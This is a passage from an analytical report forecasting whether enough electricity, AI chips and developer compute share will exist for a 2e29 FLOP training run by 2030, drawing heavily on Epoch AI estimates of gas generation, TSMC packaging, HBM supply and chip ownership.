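A developer can avoid much of the wait by building its own gas plant. xAI switched on Colossus 1 four months after the first mobile generators arrived, according to the energy data company Cleanview. For Colossus 2, it put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. In an October 2025 article, Epoch described on-site generation above 1 GW as a major challenge and knew of no AI data center planning it. Epoch estimates that by June 2026 the Colossus 2 turbines could supply about 900 MW of IT power, which is close to that level.

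Gas turbines are in short supply. The Power Bill's *AI Power Demand and the US Generation Build-Out* reports that manufacturers have sold out of large turbines until about 2029 or 2030, with lead times of around three years. These dates are a newsletter's rough estimates, but a developer without an order would have little time left before 2030. Transformers can take up to two years to arrive. *Out of Thin Air*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that deregulation alone would not solve the problem because the supply of such basic equipment is limited.

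Smaller turbines and engines are an alternative to the large machines, and xAI has shown that they can supply close to a gigawatt. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, projects that gas turbines and engines of various kinds will provide most of the new power over the next two to five years, and concludes that the industry has the technical capacity to supply the engines, pipelines and gas. New nuclear plants would follow in five to ten years, which is mostly too late for 2030.

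Adding 50 GW of gas capacity by mid-2030 would take about 14 GW a year. The United States has built faster than that before, adding a net 250 GW from 2000 to 2010, or an average of 25 GW a year. It is less certain that enough pipelines can be built. Epoch's 2024 report cites an analysis which found that the country could drill enough gas for another 100 GW of AI demand, but it also quotes the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, who saw pipeline construction as a potential obstacle. Carbon pledges have not stopped the shift to gas so far. Ostrovsky estimates that the nonrenewable share of data centers' power has risen from about 60 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2026.

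The cost of power is unlikely to deter developers. Epoch estimated in 2024 that a gas plant would cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Its estimate for Colossus 2 in June 2026 was $35.8 billion for 946 MW, or about $38,000 per kilowatt, most of it for things other than generating power. Even at three times Epoch's estimate, a gas plant without carbon capture would add less than 10 percent to the bill. A developer with tens of billions of dollars of chips on order can outbid most other customers for turbines.

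### Pausing when demand peaks

Grid operators need enough plants for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. According to Epoch, Norris and colleagues (2025) found that the US grid could serve another 76 GW of data centers if those data centers reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year. *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs article by Long and Lee (2025), gives a range of 76 to 126 GW for customers that can pause for a few hours at a time.

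Training suits this arrangement. Even if all 22 hours fell within a six-month run and the chips stopped completely, the run would lose only half a percent of its time. The run would need about a tenth of the 76 GW. But Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy, and other new customers would want the same spare capacity.

PJM has proposed a service for customers that accept interruptions and has asked FERC to let it start in March 2027. The service could help a 2030 run more than the faster studies, because it would be available much sooner. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan for compulsory cuts in supply to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection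 plan*.

Large data centers can also endanger the grid if they disconnect all at once. PJM has proposed rules that would require them to stay connected through brief disturbances, citing an incident in its region on 22 July 2026.

### Public opposition

Higher electricity bills are one reason people oppose data centers. PJM's auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, and the total annual cost rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. New Jersey's utility regulator said PJM's auction prices were the main reason household bills rose by $23 to $28 a month in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Ohio's consumer advocate and other groups asked FERC to postpone PJM's December auction because data centers could raise bills further (Monterose 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*).

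It is less clear how much of the increase data centers have caused. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that held data centers responsible for up to a quarter of a 76 percent rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. She also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study covering 2020 to 2025, which found that states with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average. The US Department of Energy wants large customers to pay for the power plants they need. Developers could afford this, and it would remove one objection to data centers.

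When developers use on-site gas plants to save time, the resulting air pollution is harder to address with money alone. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed turbines at the site. If regulators required better pollution controls or longer reviews, on-site generation would lose some of its speed advantage.

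Moratoria on new data centers could limit supply more. According to a Heatmap report listed in the newsletter Faster, Please!, opponents have already challenged the bans in court as unconstitutional. A local ban can usually only move a project elsewhere, since large developers already operate in many states (Google had data centers in 15 by 2024). Bans across several of the states with the best power supply would be much more damaging.

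### Building outside the United States

A developer could also use sites outside the United States, which Epoch's 2024 power limit did not cover. EPRI and Epoch expected about half of the world's AI capacity to be outside the country in 2030, which would mean more than 50 GW. The largest foreign site in Epoch AI's June 2026 projections is OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, with 2 million H100e by the start of 2028, an eighth of what the run needs. A site in Johor, Malaysia, was due to reach about half a million H100e in October 2026.

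Other projects will come too late to contribute much. In Saudi Arabia, DataVolt plans a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, but according to Epoch AI's data, the first 300 MW is due in 2028 and the whole site in 2031. Gulf sites, unlike American ones, are also exposed to the war in Iran. In April 2026, Epoch's Josh You judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused by the war probably would not derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

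## Whether enough chips will be made

The standard six-month run needs 16 million H100e operating by the start of July 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its operation. Manufacturers will therefore have to sell most of the chips for the run by about the end of 2029.

### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 12 inches across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For the finest layers, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know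 about AI chips* (2026).

TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, the rectangular pieces that do the arithmetic. A die can be at most 26 by 33 millimetres, the area that one exposure covers, called a reticle. Designers make bigger chips by joining several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, each have two dies.

The processor dies also need fast access to data, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides. HBM consists of stacked memory dies, and a Blackwell chip contains eight of these stacks. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer with very dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base. This process is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate").

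Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. For a chip sold in December 2029, the dies must be ready by about September.

### The steps that limit output

In 2025, memory and packaging limited how fast AI chip production could grow. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply and CoWoS packaging capacity that year, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor dies. Chip designers could in principle outbid phone makers for more dies, but there was almost no spare HBM or packaging capacity for them to buy.

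Processor dies have since become scarce too. In 2026, nearly every major family of AI chips moved to the same TSMC manufacturing process, N3. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. In 2024, Epoch thought AI chips could plausibly come to dominate TSMC's best production lines, but left this out of its main forecast.

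### Epoch's 2024 forecast

Epoch AI expected packaging and HBM to limit how fast chip production could grow until 2030. TSMC had been expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity by 30 to 100 percent a year, and Epoch assumed that AI processor die output would grow at the same rate. Industry forecasts fell in the lower half of that range. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50 percent a year, which Epoch converted to about 35 percent more chips a year after allowing for price rises. A similar forecast by AMD implied about 60 percent more.

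Epoch also assumed that chips would become 44 percent faster each year. The computing power that manufacturers add each year would then grow by a factor of between:

1.3 × 1.44 ≈ 1.9 and 2.0 × 1.44 ≈ 2.9

Epoch estimated that manufacturers would produce 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers by 2030 and use about a fifth of them for data center chips. At 40 percent utilisation, the resulting world stock of chips could perform 2e30 to 4e31 FLOP a year, which is the output of roughly 80 million to 1.6 billion H100 equivalents.

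After allowing for competition between developers and for the chips that serve users, Epoch estimated that 20 to 400 million H100e would be available for a single training run, with a median of 100 million. The median would support a run of 9e29 FLOP, more than four times the target. The bottom of the range still exceeds 16 million, but it corresponds to only 1e29 FLOP because Epoch allowed for runs as short as two months.

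### What has happened since

The world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100e at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's sales records, which cover only Nvidia and Google before that date, add up to about 1.6 million. The table gives later totals. The late 2025 total includes 4.5 million H100e from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and the 2026 total is calculated from the 2.6x growth in a year reported on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

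| Period | Sold in the period (million H100e) | Total sold by the end (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 14 | 21 |
| First half of 2026 | about 12 | about 33 |

The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are based mostly on company revenues. For most of them, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

Supply has so far beaten the forecasts made in 2024. Epoch cited expectations that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year, and Epoch's later records show 2.7 million H100s and closely related H200s. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60 percent a year through 2026, which would have meant about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of this year, but recent estimates range from 106,000 to 140,000.

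Computing power sold in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, close to the top of Epoch's range. Most of the increase came from better chips. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold rose by about 20 percent, from 2.25 to 2.7 million, while their combined computing power nearly tripled. Nvidia had replaced the H100 with the B200, which has two dies and counts as 2.5 H100s, and Google had moved to a much faster version of its TPU chip. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Blackwell chips such as the B200 made up half of the world's computing power by mid-2026.

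Growth has probably slowed since then. The 12 million H100e sold in the first half of 2026 were about 2.1 times as many as in the first half of 2025. That ratio is rough because it comes from subtracting one uncertain total from another. Epoch itself estimated in October 2026 that quarterly sales of computing power had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of its July quarter.

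A new generation of chips can raise the total quickly, as happened with Google's latest TPUs. Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. That is about half of the 3.9 million that the whole industry sold in the third quarter of 2025.

### Projecting the stock to the end of 2029

If manufacturers had sold 21 million H100e by the end of 2025, 14 million of them in that year, and yearly sales then grow by a factor g, the total at the end of 2029 is:

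21 + 14 × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴) million H100e

| Growth in yearly sales | Sold in 2029 | Total sold by end of 2029 | Still in use if chips last four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 547 million | 909 million | 888 million |
| 2x | 224 million | 441 million | 420 million |
| 1.5x | 71 million | 192 million | 171 million |

The last column removes every chip sold before 2026, because four years is a reasonable guess for a chip's working life. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years and found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Retirement makes little difference when sales grow quickly, because most chips are new. With a three-year life and 1.5x growth, the stock falls further, to 150 million.

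The run's 16 million H100e would be about 2 percent of the surviving stock at 2.5x growth and 9 percent at 1.5x. Epoch's rough benchmark in 2024 was a world total of about 100 million H100e, assuming one developer could obtain a fifth of it. All the projections in the table are well above that total.

The 1.5x case is pessimistic. If chips keep getting 44 percent faster each year, the number of chips would grow by only 4 percent a year in this case. Sales in 2026 are also well ahead of it. At 1.5x growth, manufacturers would sell 21 million H100e in the whole year, but they had already sold about 12 million by the end of June. On the other hand, 2.5x growth until 2029 would require more packaging, memory and silicon than current plans suggest will be available.

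### Packaging plans

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below are estimates by analysts and the trade press.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 | 106,000 to 140,000 |
| 2027 | 180,000 to 227,000 |
| 2028 | 220,000 to 260,000 |

Epoch took the figures for 2023 to 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce, which track the chip industry. The low figure for 2026 and the high one for 2027 come from industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, published in October 2026. The remaining forecasts come from the Taiwanese press. 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports an investment adviser's forecast of 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 220,000 a year later. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* relays a Taiwanese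 report of 260,000 at the end of 2028.

All these forecasts show a marked slowdown in growth. Capacity grew about 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025, but is forecast to grow only 15 to 22 percent in 2028. Plans for 2028 may still rise, as they have before. By July 2026, TSMC's expected need for new equipment was already 1.9 times its original estimate.

Packaging capacity gives a way to estimate the future stock without extrapolating sales. In 2025, TSMC could package about 600,000 wafers, and the chips that relied on this capacity added up to 13.6 million H100e, or roughly 23 H100e per wafer. Taking the lowest forecast for each year and assuming no expansion at all in 2029, TSMC could package about 7.8 million wafers from 2026 to 2029. The total then depends on how much more computing power each wafer yields:

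- With no improvement after 2025, the world total would reach about 200 million H100e.
- With 20 percent more per wafer each year, roughly the gain between 2024 and 2025, it would reach about 325 million.
- With 44 percent more each year, it would reach about 560 million.

The highest capacity forecasts, with a 20 percent gain, give about 390 million. A total of 325 to 390 million corresponds to yearly sales growing 1.8x to 1.9x, the bottom of Epoch's 2024 range. That total seems a more realistic central estimate than 909 million, though it leaves out packaging by TSMC's competitors.

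The computing power from each wafer will probably rise more slowly than the speed of each chip, because faster chips tend to be larger. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* describes a move from packages of 5.5 reticles today to 14 reticles in 2028. By area alone, a 12-inch wafer has room for about 15 of the smaller packages but fewer than 6 of the larger ones. TSMC is developing a method that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, but according to 世界新聞網's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝*, mass production is expected only from the end of 2028.

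The chip count gives a similar result for 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 26 million high-end AI chips that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If the average chip matched a B200, the total would be 65 million H100e, or growth of about 2.2x a year from 2025. Keeping up with 2.5x would require an average of 3.4 H100e per chip. Rubin and Google's newest TPUs could bring the average close to that, while cheaper chips would lower it.

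The same forecast casts doubt on the estimate by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, that the world is on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. They assumed that the number of chips doubles every nine months, but Epoch's nine-month doubling time refers to the computing power sold each quarter, which grows much faster than the number of chips.

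Other companies can take on some of TSMC's packaging work. TecnoAndroid reports that Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's competing technology, EMIB-T, to provide the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, or nearly a fifth of TSMC's capacity. The packaging companies ASE and Amkor are also expanding, although in 2027 much of their new work will be on ordinary server processors. 世界新聞網 reports that the shortage of advanced packaging could shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026 and ease somewhat further in 2027.

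Testing may slow chip production even where packaging capacity exists. According to Tom's Hardware, a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Chipmaking equipment, which used to arrive in three to six months, now takes as long as eight. Even with an eight-month wait, a manufacturer could order equipment in 2028 and use it to make chips for the run.

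### Memory

A memory shortage is the most plausible cause of the slow case. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips as of late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the widest they had seen in 25 years in the industry.

In 2024, Epoch cited an analyst forecast that HBM production would grow 45 percent a year until 2028, and an SK Hynix projection that demand would grow 60 percent a year. If each unit of computing power kept needing the same amount of memory, yearly sales of computing power could grow no faster than HBM supply. Growth of 45 to 60 percent a year from the 2025 level would bring the total to only 175 to 230 million H100e by the end of 2029.

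Supply has grown faster than those forecasts so far. By Micron's estimates, the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though higher prices may account for some of the increase. Newer chips also provide more computing power with the same amount of memory. IFP (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the HBM in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 75,000 B200s, which would provide 190,000 H100e, nearly twice as much computing power as the H200s.

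Memory makers can also convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, which is how they achieved much of the early growth. This raises prices for other memory buyers, because HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the next generation, HBM4, could use nearly four times as much (The Decoder attributes both figures to SemiAnalysis). In 2025, AI demand was already raising memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles.

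### Silicon and lithography machines

Epoch was right that processor wafers would not be the main limit in the first few years of the forecast, but they could become one if sales of computing power kept growing 2.5x a year. The AI chips of 2025 used about 400,000 advanced wafers, and each wafer provided 34 H100e. If that figure rose 20 percent a year, a wafer would provide about 70 H100e in 2029, and the 547 million H100e in the fast projection would need 7.8 million wafers. Epoch expected leading-edge capacity to grow 5 to 20 percent a year, which would take it from about 3.35 million wafers in 2025 to between 4.1 and 6.9 million in 2029. The fast projection would therefore need more than the world's entire supply.

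The central estimate is far less demanding, with manufacturers selling about 126 million H100e in 2029. Making them would take 1.8 million wafers, or between a quarter and just under half of the total. TSMC could meet much of that demand without waiting for new EUV machines by giving AI chips capacity that phone makers use today, but the scope for this is already shrinking on N3. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubin chips, under 3 percent of the shipments that DIGITIMES expects in 2027.

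Beyond that, TSMC has to build new factories and equip them. It was slow to start, and its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis expected that TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for at least two more years. Factories that open in 2028 would still be in time to make chips sold in 2029. ASML's monopoly matters most at this stage because TSMC has no other supplier if the EUV machines arrive late.

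### A slowdown in orders

Manufacturers will not expand if customers stop ordering more. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that AI companies' capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that rapid growth after 2026 is not guaranteed. Broadcom's forecasts imply slower growth. Its revenue from AI chips more than tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business might double in 2027.

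The world's stock of chips would keep growing even if orders stopped growing. If sales reach about 30 million H100e in 2026 and stay at that level through 2029, the total would be about 140 million. If spending stayed constant instead, the total would be higher, because the price of computing power keeps falling.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, and so is all of its advanced packaging. Its Arizona plant can produce the most advanced dies but cannot package them, so TSMC flies the wafers to Taiwan, according to TecnoAndroid. TSMC plans to add packaging in Arizona, and GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States from the first half of 2028. Until the Arizona packaging plant opens, a war or blockade that cut Taiwan off would halt nearly all production of leading AI chips, including those with American-made dies.

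The effect of a supply shock on the run would depend on when it happened. On the central estimate, manufacturers will have sold about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, 107 million by the end of 2027 and 202 million by the end of 2028. If supply stopped at the end of 2026, the run would need almost a third of all the AI chips in the world, with no replacements for those that failed. If it stopped at the end of 2028, the run would need 8 percent. A shock in the next year or so would therefore be the most likely to put 2e29 FLOP out of reach by 2030, whereas one in late 2029 would mainly affect later, larger runs.

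### Export controls

Export controls mostly change who gets the chips. In January 2026, the United States began to allow case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the level of the H200. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. If the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could not grow, making a million H200s would displace about 750,000 B200s, or 1.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That is about 6 percent of likely 2026 sales, a small loss for developers outside China.

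The controls matter much more for a Chinese developer. The United States and its allies restrict sales of EUV machines, HBM and finished chips to China, and Huawei, the main Chinese designer, has to use a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. If China's share stayed at a tenth, the country would have 33 to 39 million H100e at the end of 2029 on the central estimate, and a six-month run would take 40 to 50 percent of them.

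## How much of the world's compute one run could get

A world stock of several hundred million H100e would not make the run possible by itself. Several developers compete for those chips, and each also needs chips to serve customers and try out new ideas. The run share is the fraction of the world's compute stock that one developer can give to one training run:

run share = developer's share of world compute × part used for research and training × part of that used for the run

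Epoch's 2024 report explains this premise mostly in an appendix and footnotes, so it is easy to miss. But it matters as much as the number of chips, because if the share one run can get halves, the world needs twice as many chips to support a run of the same size.

### How Epoch arrived at 26 percent

Epoch AI started with the company that had the most chips. It estimated that Google had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e at the start of 2024, out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. Its best guess for Google's share was a third, with a range of 20 to 50 percent. Epoch then assumed that the leading company would use 80 percent of its compute for training and could put all of that into a single run:

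33% × 80% ≈ 26%

The range of 16 to 40 percent comes from multiplying both ends of Google's range by 80 percent. Epoch treated the 80 percent as certain, although it is less well supported than Google's range.

It rests on a short argument about growth. Suppose a developer needs as much compute to serve a model as it used to train it, and that training compute grows 4x a year. If the 2029 model took one unit of compute to train, serving it in 2030 takes one unit, while training the 2030 model takes four. Training therefore gets four units out of five, or 80 percent. (Epoch's footnote describes the split as three quarters to one quarter, which would make it 75 percent.)

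The argument assumes that customers in 2030 are still using the 2029 model. If the developer also has to serve a newer and more popular model that year, less compute is left for training. The 80 percent figure also depends on training compute growing 4x a year, which is what the report set out to test. With 2x growth, the same reasoning gives only 67 percent. The largest problem is that the argument assigns all compute not used for serving to a single training run, when developers also use a great deal of it on experiments and on models they never release.

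### Who uses the chips

Google's one-third share refers to ownership, and the biggest owners of AI chips rent many of them out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the division that develops Google's Gemini models, had access to about 46 percent of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The interval is wide, at 32 to 67 percent, because Google does not publish the figure. If the fraction was similar at the start of 2024, DeepMind was using about 15 percent of the world's compute, less than half the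 share Epoch assumed.

The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of how much compute five leading developers used for all purposes in December 2025. By then manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, because new chips take time to install. The last column divides each developer's central estimate by that range.

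| Developer | Compute used (million H100e, 90% interval) | Share of the world's operating compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | 11 to 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | 10 to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | 7 to 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | 6 to 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 4 to 5% |

The figure for OpenAI is among the better supported. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives a very similar result, 1.64 million H100e. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote to its own investors. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how much compute Google and Meta use for other things, such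 as choosing which posts and ads to show people.

Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world's operating compute if 16 million H100e were running, and 51 percent if only 12 million were. Epoch judges that they probably used less than half. On these central estimates, even the largest developer used well under 20 percent, including what it used for customers and experiments.

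### Research, final runs and serving customers

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Dwarkesh (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, estimates that serving took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half or more by July 2026. He also argues that AI companies don't want serving to dominate their compute use, because they see today's revenue mainly as a way to pay for training better models.

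Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its IPO filing shows compute costs of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66 percent of this went to training, research and internal use of its Claude models, up from at least 51 percent a year earlier. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same year, so rapid sales growth does not necessarily reduce research's share of compute spending. But Anthropic also said that customers wanted more compute than it had, and the serving share would presumably have been higher had it met that demand.

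Most research compute does not go into final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The research spending figures come from stock market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and from an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

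| Company | Spending on research compute | Part that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figure for MiniMax is the least certain, because about 40 percent of its training cost comes from one video model whose compute is known only roughly. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the leaders can skip many experiments by copying what already works, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. A developer attempting the first run of 2e29 FLOP would have nobody to copy at that scale, so OpenAI is probably the closest comparison.

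Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger part of operations than of spending. But spending is more useful for estimating the run share, because it reflects how many chips a run occupies and for how long. A more relevant problem is that they count generating training data separately from the final run. If a developer generates the data for that particular model, the work counts towards the 2e29 FLOP, so the percentages in the table are somewhat too low.

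These percentages also cover a whole year, whereas the run share is the share of chips a run uses while it lasts. A six-month run on half of a developer's research chips uses only a quarter of its research compute for the year, if the number of chips stays constant. By the same conversion, OpenAI's 9.6 percent is equivalent to about 19 percent of its research chips for six months. The equivalent figures are 25 percent for Z.ai and 45 percent for MiniMax.

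### How large the world stock would have to be

Take a developer with 20 percent of the world's compute. It uses half for research and training, and half of that for one run:

20% × 50% × 50% = 5%

The standard six-month run needs 16 million H100e. If one run can get 5 percent of the world's compute, the world stock has to be 320 million H100e. If it can get 26 percent, which is Epoch's figure, a stock of about 60 million is enough, roughly twice what manufacturers had sold by the middle of 2026.

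The next table shows the largest six-month run for different projections of the chip stock and shares of it used by the run. The fast and slow projections assume 2.5x and 1.5x growth in yearly chip sales, and the central one follows packaging plans. All three leave out chips sold before 2026.

| Stock in use | 2% run share | 5% run share | 10% run share | 26% run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: 888 million H100e | 2.2e29 | 5.6e29 | 1.1e30 | 2.9e30 |
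| Central: about 335 million | 8e28 | 2.1e29 | 4.2e29 | 1.1e30 |
| Slow: 171 million | 4e28 | 1.1e29 | 2.2e29 | 5.6e29 |

With a 5 percent share and fast growth, the developer could carry out a run of 5.6e29 FLOP, nearly three times the target. A 26 percent share with slow growth would allow a run of the same size. Among the table's combinations with a run share of 5 percent or more, only a 5 percent share with slow growth falls short, providing about half the compute needed.

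On the central projection, though, a 5 percent share is only just enough, so growth slightly slower than expected would leave too little compute for the run. The 2 percent column shows roughly the share the developer would have if it divided its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024. At that share, only the fast projection provides enough.

No known training run has come close to a 5 percent share. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 was about 1 percent or less of the world's stock at the start of 2024. Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's records as of mid-2026, used as much compute as 40,000 H100s would deliver in six months at 8 bits and 40 percent utilisation. That many chips would be about 0.6 percent of the 6.9 million H100e sold by the end of 2024. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 400 times as large as Grok 4, while the central projection for the stock is about 49 times that 2024 total. Such a run would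 therefore need about eight times Grok 4's share of the world's chips. Unless chip production grows much faster than current plans imply, it cannot keep training compute on its 4x trend by itself.

Epoch also applied its 26 percent to electricity. If the developer in the example keeps all its chips in the United States, and the country has half of the world's AI capacity, its run would get about 10 percent of US AI capacity. That is 5 GW if US capacity reaches EPRI's 50 GW, and 10 GW if it reaches 100 GW. The run needs around 8 GW, so a run with a small share could be short of power even if it had enough chips.

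### Raising the share

The best reply to these low numbers is that they describe what developers have chosen to do, while the claim is about what one developer could do. A developer with 20 percent of the stock could put all its research chips into the run, which would double the run's share of the stock to 10 percent. That would be just enough even under the slow projection, but the developer would have to stop most other research for six months while its competitors continued theirs.

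A fast-growing developer can limit the disruption to its other work by using new clusters for training first and for serving customers later. Epoch AI assumed this in a footnote to the 2024 report. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, chips installed in the past six months make up half of the total. OpenAI could in principle give all of them to one run without taking chips from existing work, as long as that work needed no new chips for six months.

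This method is much less effective when growth is slow. Chips less than six months old make up 29 percent of the developer's computing power if the total grows 2x a year, but only 18 percent if it grows 1.5x. A developer with a fifth of the world's stock could therefore give the run 5.9 percent of that stock from new chips alone at 2x growth, and 3.7 percent at 1.5x. On the slow projection, 3.7 percent is only about 6 million H100e, so the developer would also have to take chips from customers or other research.

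Anthropic describes its compute as one pool shared by all its work, which suggests that it can move capacity between serving and training. But the pool contains several types of chip. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, at the end of 2025, with Nvidia chips and Google TPUs making up most of the rest. If one run can't combine different types of chip, it can use only part of the pool. Taking chips away from customers is also expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's models brought in $16.3 billion in revenue and cost $2.4 billion to serve.

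Developers can also obtain a larger share of the world's compute. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and expected both to keep growing faster than the industry. Later data support this. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. The world's computing capacity, by comparison, grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026.

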